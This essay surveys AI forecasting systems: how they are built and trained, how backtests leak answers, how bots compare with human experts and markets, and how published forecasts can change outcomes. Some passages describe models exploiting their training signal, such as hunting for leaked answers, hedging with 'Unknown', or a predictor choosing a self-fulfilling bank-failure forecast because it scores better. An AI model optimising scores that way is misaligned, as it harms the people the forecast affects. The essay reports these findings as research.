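The last step corrects habitual errors. If a system's past forecasts were too close to 50%, its developers can multiply the log-odds of each new forecast by a constant chosen using old questions. A constant of 1.3 turns 80% into about 86% and 20% into about 14%.

The averaging and the correction are ordinary arithmetic, but every step before them depends on a general model. The research also requires the model to work as an agent that plans the search, picks tools, starts copies of itself and decides when it has read enough. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A system that can do this could also do a lot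 of other office work. It counts as a forecaster because its developers gave it a narrow task and mostly read-only tools.

AI companies built general models, and forecasting companies then used them to make forecasts. Today's machine forecasters therefore don't show that forecasting skill can be built before general ability.

### Learning from what happened

Mantic believes that the models behind the most successful tournament systems had no special training in forecasting. Some developers do train models specifically to forecast. They take a question that has resolved, hide the outcome from the model, and have it make several forecasts. They score each one, usually with the Brier score, and adjust the model to make the better forecasts more likely.

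A proper scoring rule should give a model its best expected score when it forecasts honestly, but the training algorithm can undo this. GRPO, a popular algorithm, compares each forecast's score with the average of its group, then divides the difference by the group's spread. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division changes what the model learns to report. If an outcome has a true chance q, the training target becomes q divided by the spread of scores that the forecasts would get if that outcome happened, rescaled so that the targets for all outcomes add up to 1.

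For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, when the model's forecasts cluster closely together, their formula works out to roughly

target odds = true odds × odds of the current forecast.

If the true chance is 70% and the model already forecasts 70%, both odds are 7 to 3. The target becomes 49 to 9, or about 84%, and it keeps rising as the forecasts rise. Ye and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in their own runs. The division barely changed how often the model picked the right outcome, but it made the model's probabilities too extreme. They left it out of their final method, as several other groups had done.

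Even with a sound algorithm, a model learns slowly from outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* gives the example of a six-sided die. The right forecast for a six is 1/6, but a single roll shows only whether a six came up. The model needs many questions before luck averages out, and people on forecasting sites don't write nearly enough of them.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had language models write the questions from about 248,000 old news articles from five outlets. One model wrote up to three questions for each article and took the answers from its text. An example question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). A second model removed questions that the article didn't clearly settle, kept the best one from each article, and checked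 for wording that gave the answer away. More than 40% of the questions selected at that point contained their own answer. The filtering reduced about 745,000 candidates to 52,000.

Filtering the training questions mattered more than their number. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for leaked answers. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

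Chandak and colleagues mostly avoided yes-or-no questions, because a model gets half of them right by guessing, and training then rewards whatever bad reasoning came before the guess. They also had to add a bonus for correct answers to the reward. A model trained on a Brier-type score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time, because an unlikely guess added little to its score even when correct. The bonus cut that share to about 4%.

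All of this relies on a language model learning nothing after its training data end. If the data end two years ago, developers can immediately test the model on last year's events and, as the Hindustan Times notes, wipe its memory and run the same question again. The model must not see later news, though, so Chandak and colleagues searched a frozen archive and used only articles published at least a month before each question resolved.

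### Small models against large ones

Chandak and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it got a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times as large. It also gave more correct answers than a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, but fewer than some other large models. An earlier paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained models on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 artificial ones. Averaging seven runs of its best model gave a Brier score of 0.190, which the paper describes as significantly better than the scores of much larger models.

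Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores zero, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research material and forecasting tools, training added about 3 points instead of 7.

Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, but the test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. A model trained on events from autumn 2025 may have learned things that help with questions about the spring. Some of the seven points could therefore reflect knowledge of 2025 rather than forecasting skill.

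Ye and colleagues avoided this by training on events up to February 2026 and testing on events from March to May. They used GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time, and 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket. The model searched a news archive and forecast most events on several dates, and each forecast was scored separately. Their Brier score adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, so scores are higher than for yes-or-no questions, and assigning equal probability to every outcome scores 0.771. Training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626. The untrained model reached 0.671 with a good scaffold, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model, scored 0.624 with the same tools. The test had only 230 events, too few to show whether the trained model or Claude forecasts better.

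When Ye and colleagues tried Chandak's training method on the same model, its score on these questions worsened to 0.765, though it improved on a second benchmark. They suggest that a model trained on articles chosen for it doesn't learn to search for its own. The trained model made about 8 tool calls per forecast, compared with about 12 for the untrained model.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports training a Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and letting it search the web during training. The model uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better), at about 5% of the cost. It beat three other leading models by wider margins.

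But these are yes-or-no questions, and answering 50% to all of them scores 0.25. Every AI system in the comparison did slightly worse than that. The Polymarket crowd, whose prices the systems couldn't see, scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out any that were nearly settled according to market prices. Training did make the small model's forecasts less wrong and better calibrated, but the experiment is weak evidence that the model learned to predict events.

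One of their published examples shows the same thing. The model was asked, as of June 11, 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30. It searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign and reasoned as if that election were still to come. A filter blocked both pages it tried to open. The model gave a probability of 20% and the question resolved "no", so it received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

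### When the answer leaks

Afifi used a filter because testing a forecaster on past events, known as backtesting, fails if the forecaster can find out what happened. Many researchers have tried to prevent this by limiting search results to pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 393 resolved questions and almost 39,000 pages from Google. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave the answer outright.

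One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's date filter returned an article from 2016, but a list of related stories on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023, so a model could find the answer there instead of forecasting it. The date printed on a page isn't a reliable check either. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

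El Lahib and colleagues then gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of pages for 93 questions whose answers had leaked through Google search. With pages free of later information, it scored 0.242 (lower is better), barely better than its 0.244 with no pages. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it outright, it scored 0.108. That score alone would make the model look like a very good forecaster.

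A question can also reveal its own answer if a researcher collects only questions that have already resolved. For example, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can be in the set only if the war has happened, because a "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2036. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset revealed their answers in this way, and at least 10% in another.

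The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran into these problems in September 2024, when it announced that a system made of two GPT-4o prompts and a basic web search could forecast at a superhuman level. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, published the same month, collected the objections. The result didn't seem to hold up when the researcher Danny Halawi tried another set of questions, and information from after the forecast dates had contaminated the data. The system also beat the human crowd only after a statistical correction, and FutureSearch asked whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been corrected the same way.

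FutureSearch declared an interest, since two prompts that could beat the crowd would have made much of its own work unnecessary. But readers elsewhere had similar doubts. A comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised checking that the model's knowledge really stopped at the official cutoff, and said the real test would be predicting future events. The doubt about the cutoff was reasonable. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told one version that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. They couldn't rule out a lucky guess, because the press had already discussed a possible visit.

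The 2024 claim failed, but machines may still be able to forecast that well. Later systems have done well on live questions, whose answers don't yet exist and so can't leak. The failure does mean that a backtest on the open web deserves little trust, and that the frozen archives of Chandak and Ye are worth the extra effort. Afifi and colleagues did search the live web, with three layers of filtering, but their scores were so poor that leaks probably didn't inflate them much.

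### How much comes from the general model

Forecasting scores have risen with general ability, even when nobody was training models to forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, general models gain about 0.9 points a month on a scale used by Metaculus, and a good scaffold adds about as much as nine months of that progress. The scaffold estimate was about nine months old, and people in the field thought it too low. Even so, a developer who stopped updating the underlying model would probably lose the scaffold's advantage within a year or two.

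The bot that won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 also suggests that special engineering isn't decisive. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The bot beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. Luck plays a large part in one tournament, but an amateur could hardly have come close to winning if most of the bot's skill hadn't come from the general model. De Neufville had argued in 2025 that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. He changed his mind partly because they had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which requires very different reasoning from election forecasting.

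But general reasoning isn't always enough for forecasting. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports the finding in its title. Its instructions for writing questions call for four short answers that could all solve the same scientific problem, three of them approaches that experts would seriously consider, so a model can't succeed by ruling out implausible ones. Training in forecasting can also make up for a good deal of model size. Lightning Rod (2026), a company that sells forecasting models, says that a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor scored 67.7 on the live benchmark ForecastBench, against 69.3 for the superforecasters' median forecast.

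A small model can still be general, however. The 8-billion-parameter model from Chandak and colleagues started out as Qwen3, which had already learned from a wide range of text and could write essays and computer programs. The forecaster's success shows that good forecasting may need less computing power than people assumed, but not that it needs less general ability. Every forecaster of world events trained in these papers began as a general model.

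Ye and colleagues come closest to showing what forecasting training adds. They collected the articles their model found before and after training, then gave each set to the untrained and trained models without letting them search. The untrained model scored 0.702 with its own articles and 0.686 with the trained model's (lower is better). The trained model scored 0.642 with the untrained model's articles and 0.628 with its own. About a fifth of the improvement came from finding better evidence, and the rest from using the same evidence better. Having any articles at all made a bigger difference than training, since the untrained model scored 0.801 without them.

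Branwen expected agents to gain an advantage from choosing what to learn, and this result gives a first indication of its size. The advantage here was real but modest. Picking articles from an archive is a limited form of choice, and a system that could run experiments might gain more.

The same numbers are fairly encouraging for LawZero, which wants a predictor that knows a great deal but doesn't act. The trained model got most of its improvement while reading articles that another system had fetched. In principle, a simple search program could fetch them, and the predictor would never need to plan or use tools. But this model had gone through the usual training, including training to act as an agent, and nobody knows yet how well a predictor would forecast without that training.

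The evidence is better for Finnveden's milder proposal, which is to advance forecasting ahead of more dangerous abilities. Training on a few thousand well-chosen questions can make a model forecast as well as a much stronger one, and nothing suggests that it improves the model's ability to design viruses by the same amount. Chandak and colleagues did find that their model also became better calibrated on tests of science and general knowledge, but this seems harmless and probably useful.

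Some forecasting researchers see their work as relevant to building general intelligence. Chandak and colleagues connect forecasting with "long-standing challenges in the quest for general intelligence", such as seeking information efficiently and updating a picture of the world. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* discusses how AI might get from mathematics and programming to general intelligence, and presents forecasting as a broader subject than either, but one where the answers still arrive eventually. If these researchers are right, a large enough effort to build forecasters first would also be an effort to build general AI. Training methods are already moving in that direction. Mantic trained its model with research prepared in advance, and suggested letting the model search during training. By October, Ye and Afifi had both done this, which means rewarding a model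 for carrying out a task in many steps.

### The trouble with distant questions

Governments would most like help with questions about the next five or ten years, but models have had almost no training on these. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) drew part of its training set from questions written to resolve within three to seven days. Afifi's questions resolved within 7 to 90 days. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event, instead of one, helped more with distant forecasts. The gain was 0.072 when the outcome was more than 14 days away and 0.017 within the last three days. This is encouraging, but two weeks is still much shorter than five or ten years.

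Waiting for outcomes is impractical if each round of training takes five years. Developers could ask thousands of questions at once, but the answers wouldn't be independent. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 that faces many questions about American politics in 2025. It could pick a winner for the 2024 election and answer every question on that assumption. About half the time, the guess would be right and the forecaster would score very well. Training on those questions could therefore reward luck, and adding another thousand questions about the same year wouldn't fix the problem.

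A commenter on FutureSearch's article proposed training a large model only on text from before 2014, asking it about the following decade, and scoring the answers automatically. Google could do this, since it is rumored to have copies of the internet from many years ago. FutureSearch said it would probably try something like this, but warned that the model would learn partly how to forecast and partly what had happened after 2014, and only the forecasting skill would help with the 2030s. Putting the questions in date order reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a model that has just trained on events up to one month and then forecasts the next still isn't practicing forecasts of the distant future.

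Researchers can at least check whether long-range forecasts agree with one another. If a model gives a 30% chance of a war by 2027 and a 20% chance of the same war by 2028, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, and researchers can tell without waiting for either date. Chandak and colleagues ran similar checks on questions reaching to 2028, and training improved their model's results by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. They cite earlier work in which consistency correlated with accuracy, but that work used questions that had already resolved. Nobody knows whether the correlation holds for forecasts made many years ahead, because competent machine forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment is still better at forecasting that far ahead.

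## How accurate machine forecasters are

The best machine forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human ones on questions that resolve within a few months under precise rules. This was not true in mid-2025. The best evidence comes from contests in which people and machines answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs these contests under the name FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 machine forecasters, which Metaculus calls bots, forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Ten of the platform's top human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

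Metaculus then compares a team of the ten Pros with a team of ten bots. It picks the bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

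100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

When the bots forecast 70% and the Pros forecast 80%, the bots score about −13 if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the bots score about +41, because they gave that outcome 30% and the Pros gave it 20%. An average of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

Metaculus has published these averages since 2024, most recently on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The confidence interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well.

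| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 (worked out from the p-value) |

If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. A score of −0.26 would mean 0.3% less.

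If the two teams were equally skilled, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The interval still allows either team to be several points ahead, so this doesn't prove that they are equally skilled. The change from spring to summer could easily be luck too (p = 0.784). The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much harder to explain by luck, because the two intervals don't come close to overlapping. Some of that jump could still come from the questions, which differ each season, because easy questions give neither team much room to pull ahead.

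The best individual forecasters are still people. In the summer contest, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Metaculus considers individual rankings less reliable than the team comparison, because luck is more likely to misplace someone when there are many contestants. But luck at the top of the rankings should have favored the bots, since there were 274 of them and only ten Pros.

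The bots do better as a team because averaging cancels some of their errors. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weak bots, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The teams that are evenly matched are therefore ten good bots and ten professionals, and a customer who buys a single machine forecaster may get slightly worse forecasts.

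In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins when they did better. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical questions. Metaculus warns against making much of these differences between question types, since only nine questions were multiple-choice and 21 were numerical.

### ForecastBench and its old human scores

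The term "superforecaster" does not usually refer to Metaculus's Pros. ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, is the only benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from databases on topics such as stock prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. An example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and converts them to another scale. According to the research organization Epoch AI, this scale runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

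AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The Institute says these questions suit language models because they involve looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. Market questions more often require judgment about events without close precedents. In July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

On the overall score, the Institute couldn't statistically distinguish the superforecasters from Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or from entries by xAI (p = 0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). The Cassi result is reasonably good evidence of parity. The other results are weaker evidence, because a p-value of 0.14 could also occur if the superforecasters were somewhat better and the test had too few questions to confirm it.

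The Institute cautioned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, because it last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024. It also noted that the rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which fits parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

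Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected more strongly to the Institute's comparison of improving machines with a July 2024 snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and research has found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. The benchmark does use the median of a group, however, which captures some of the benefit of a team without the discussion.

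In August, Good Judgment's Warren Hatch wrote in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems and the superforecasters had not answered any of the same questions, which the Institute had confirmed. ForecastBench adjusts for this on market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compares superforecasters with Cassi, a machine forecaster, by subtracting the market's Brier score from theirs, so a lower adjusted score is better. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. On those questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173 (interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi's adjusted score, on a separate and later set of questions, is −0.0220 (interval −0.0403 to −0.0055).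 Cassi's lead is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these scores.

The adjustment assumes that beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on both sets of questions. Dominus found that this isn't quite true, because forecasters do better against the market when its price is near 50%. But correcting for the mix of prices in the superforecasters' questions changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Markets may also have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI. If so, Cassi's result would be more impressive than it looks.

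Hatch wants a contest in which people and machines get the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules. FutureEval already comes close to this, but it uses Pros instead of superforecasters. In July, *Not So Fast* cited FutureEval contests as evidence that Pros beat AI "by a large margin". The spring result, which Metaculus published in September, was much closer.

### Forecasting or copying the market

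ForecastBench gives each forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, so an AI system could repeat that price as its forecast. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

The Institute ran its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the price in their instructions and once without. According to Dominus, the typical run without the price scored 51.5 on the 100-point scale, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price, it scored 68.1, less than the 70.93 that copying the price would have scored.

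Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse and none did reliably better. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, seemed to beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 taken separately. Dominus estimated that, with so many tests, about two entries with no real advantage would seem to beat it by luck. But other people had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the tests, so they deserve more attention than if they had been picked from the list afterward.

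The test compared forecasters with the market price on the day the forecast was due. Dominus describes the result as a failure to beat the price that each forecaster was shown, but that price was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 instead of 0.0767. Some of the 442 forecasters may therefore have matched the price they were shown. Even so, 75% of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than copying that price would have.

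Many of these prices are also hard to improve on. About half of the questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered the outcome nearly certain.

Good Judgment also summarizes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but a 93% forecast would have had a Brier score of only 0.005, against zero for the superforecasters, and a single correct forecast can't show whether 100% was good judgment or overconfidence.

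An AI system that mostly repeats market prices adds little where a liquid market exists. AI forecasts would be more useful on questions that no market covers, but the evidence on their accuracy there is mixed. The basic models were close to useless without a market price, but they lacked the search tools and scaffolds of the best systems. Those systems do well on dataset questions, which have no market price to copy. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table for these questions.

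### What a tournament win is worth

On September 5, 2026, Jeffrey Liang's bot became the first AI system to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, open to both people and machines. The Hindustan Times reported that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In the previous Cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third.

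Astral Codex Ten says a Cup has about fifty questions, so luck can affect the rankings a lot. On August 20, about two weeks before the summer Cup ended, the leaderboard in de Neufville's essay showed AI systems in first, fourth and fifth place. By the end, an AI system had risen to second and FutureSearch had entered the top five, so a few questions can evidently change the top places.

A machine's win is also weaker evidence of skill when many machines compete. If 50 regular contestants had exactly equal skill and ten of them were machines (invented numbers), a machine would win one Cup in five by chance alone. Machines would take at least three of the top five places only about 5% of the time, so the September result suggests that the best machines are better than the typical regular entrant. It doesn't show that they are better than the best people, many of whom may not have entered.

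A bot's rank among all entrants can overstate its accuracy. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But many people answer only a few questions, and the Cup rewards sustained accuracy on as many questions as possible. Metaculus (2026) reported that among the 54 contestants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, the same bot was still 33rd, which is below the middle. Bots can keep forecasting without breaks, so they should rank higher in the full table than their accuracy alone would justify.

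De Neufville works with Preseen and would benefit from a more generous reading of such tournament ranks, but he says they are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. That seems right. The Cup results are consistent with the FutureEval evidence but add little to it.

### Profits and losses

Some developers also bet on their forecasts. From June to September, FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. By September, one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, though his company didn't finish in the Cup's top five.

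Turning $35 into $1.94 million means doubling the money almost 16 times. A gambler who staked everything on each fair coin toss would win 16 in a row about once in 65,536 attempts, so about 15 in a million such gamblers would succeed. A 60% chance of winning each bet makes a run of 16 about 18 times more likely, but still rare. The Preseen developer may well have had a real advantage, but people hear about the sixth-best return in a market's history and not about similar traders who lost their $35 in the first week.

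Profits also depend on how much a trader bets, so a trader can forecast well and still lose money, or get rich by betting recklessly. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader correctly believes that the chance is 65%. She makes an average profit of 5 cents per contract. But if she makes ten such bets in a row and bets all her money each time, she will go broke almost 99% of the time.

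The machines did worse in a more systematic test. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six leading general models traded on Kalshi with real money, and each lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports that each model started with $10,000 and traded for 57 days, and attributes part of their difficulty to having full control of their bets. The same models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket. *Prediction Arena* found that forecast accuracy mattered most for a model's results, followed by bet size.

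These losses are compatible with the profits at FutureSearch and Preseen, whose systems are more specialized. Profits are also compatible with Dominus's finding that almost nobody beats the market on ForecastBench. ForecastBench requires a forecast on nearly every question, while a trader can choose to bet only when a price looks wrong. An AI system could therefore be worse than the market on average and still make money. Such a system would be less useful to a minister, who can't choose to face only the decisions it forecasts well.

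### Questions the contests don't ask

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) says that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best human performance on traditional forecasting questions. The contests support the claim that AI forecasters equal the best humans, or come close, on well-specified questions a few months ahead, but they don't yet show that AI forecasters do better. The contests provide much less evidence about other kinds of forecast.

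Most of what researchers know about longer horizons comes from studies of human forecasters. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single encouraging study of human forecasts over 25 years. No comparable record exists for machines. The Cup lasts four months, and the questions in the spring FutureEval contest all resolved by the end of May.

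Good average accuracy can hide biases in crowd forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, with horizons from hours to years. The probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas with the largest consequences. An AI system that relies on market prices could pick up the same biases.

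Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to test, and a forecaster can do very well in these contests while being badly wrong about catastrophes. If the true chance of a deadly pandemic next year is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten. That difference might greatly change how much a minister spends on vaccines, but it worsens the forecaster's average Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters was almost 60 times as large, and even that could easily be luck.

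Every contest also gives forecasters a list of questions written by someone else, so it doesn't test whether they can work out what to ask. They get no points, for example, for noticing in the first week of an outbreak that someone should be asking about it. Hatch says that in geopolitics, policy and new technology, finding the right question is often much of the difficulty.

The minister's question about what would follow if the border closed was conditional. Astral Codex Ten's November essay reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the Institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

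Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal causes, so the Institute is also trying out a method based on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to observe its effect directly. They can then check whether an AI system predicted that effect. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment could at least show how much less accurate a system is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

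Scores don't measure the quality of explanations either, since a forecast can be right for bad reasons. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, has published probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It includes the AI systems' reasoning, so readers can look for mistakes. De Neufville says that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, are too confident in their reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make, though he adds that human forecasters have these problems too.

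The best human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, by the end of the year. Some experts see these misses as one large error that affected many related questions, and expect forecasts to improve. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies fails when technology changes this quickly. The Institute's experts said that telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't help much, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out what would follow. For now, a good record on elections and oil prices is weak evidence that an AI forecaster could be used to advise governments on when to slow AI down.

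## Can a forecast stay honest when it changes what it predicts?

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't change the chance of the event. John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in a 1956 paper on the value of information, which, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. The assumption is safe for rain, but a published forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely.

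### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

Suppose a newspaper publishes a machine's forecast of whether a bank will fail this month. In this invented example, if the published chance is below 30%, depositors leave their money where it is, and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If the published chance is 30% or more, so many people withdraw their savings that the bank has a 98% chance of failing.

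A forecast of 50% would be wrong, because the resulting panic would raise the chance to 98%. But a forecast of either 10% or 98% would be accurate once printed. A newspaper that printed either number about many such banks would be perfectly calibrated.

The two forecasts get different Brier scores, however. An accurate forecast of q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.0196 at 98%. A predictor that minimizes its expected score will therefore publish 98%, which makes the bank's failure very likely, only because that outcome is easier to predict.

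A forecast is performative when publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the term into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Such forecasts are common. The property website Zillow's price estimates affect what houses sell for, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). A forecast of a traffic jam can prove wrong because drivers who see it avoid the road. Sometimes people want the forecast to fail, as when doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it, an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026).

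### When an accurate forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem doomed economic forecasting, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe the reply that three other scholars made in the 1950s. If f(p) is the chance of the event after someone publishes the forecast p, then an accurate forecast is a fixed point, a value of p for which f(p) = p. If f has no sudden jumps, at least one fixed point must exist. This is because the chance can't be below the forecast when the forecast is 0%, and can't be above it when the forecast is 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range.

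If a small change in the forecast can make people's response jump, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays accurate once people see it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who defies every forecast he sees. If the forecast gives him less than a 50% chance of doing something, he does it, and otherwise he doesn't. A machine might predict Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he never sees the forecasts, but it has no accurate forecast to show him.

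Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on the outcomes that followed its last release. They called a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the outcomes it causes. They found that retraining leads to such a model when, roughly, the world reacts weakly enough to the predictions. For probability forecasts under a proper scoring rule, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point.

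Suppose the chance of a recession is 16% plus one-fifth of the chance that a central bank publishes, because companies cut back when they read a gloomy forecast. If the bank first publishes 50%, the true chance is 26%. If it then publishes 26%, the chance falls to 21.2%, and publishing 21.2% lowers it to 20.24%. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to the fixed point of 20%.

Retraining works less well for the bank. If the first forecast is 25%, the bank's chance of failure is 10%, the next forecast is 10%, and nothing more changes. If the first forecast is 35%, the forecasts settle at 98%. Retraining itself favors neither result, so a ten-point difference in the first forecast determines which one depositors get.

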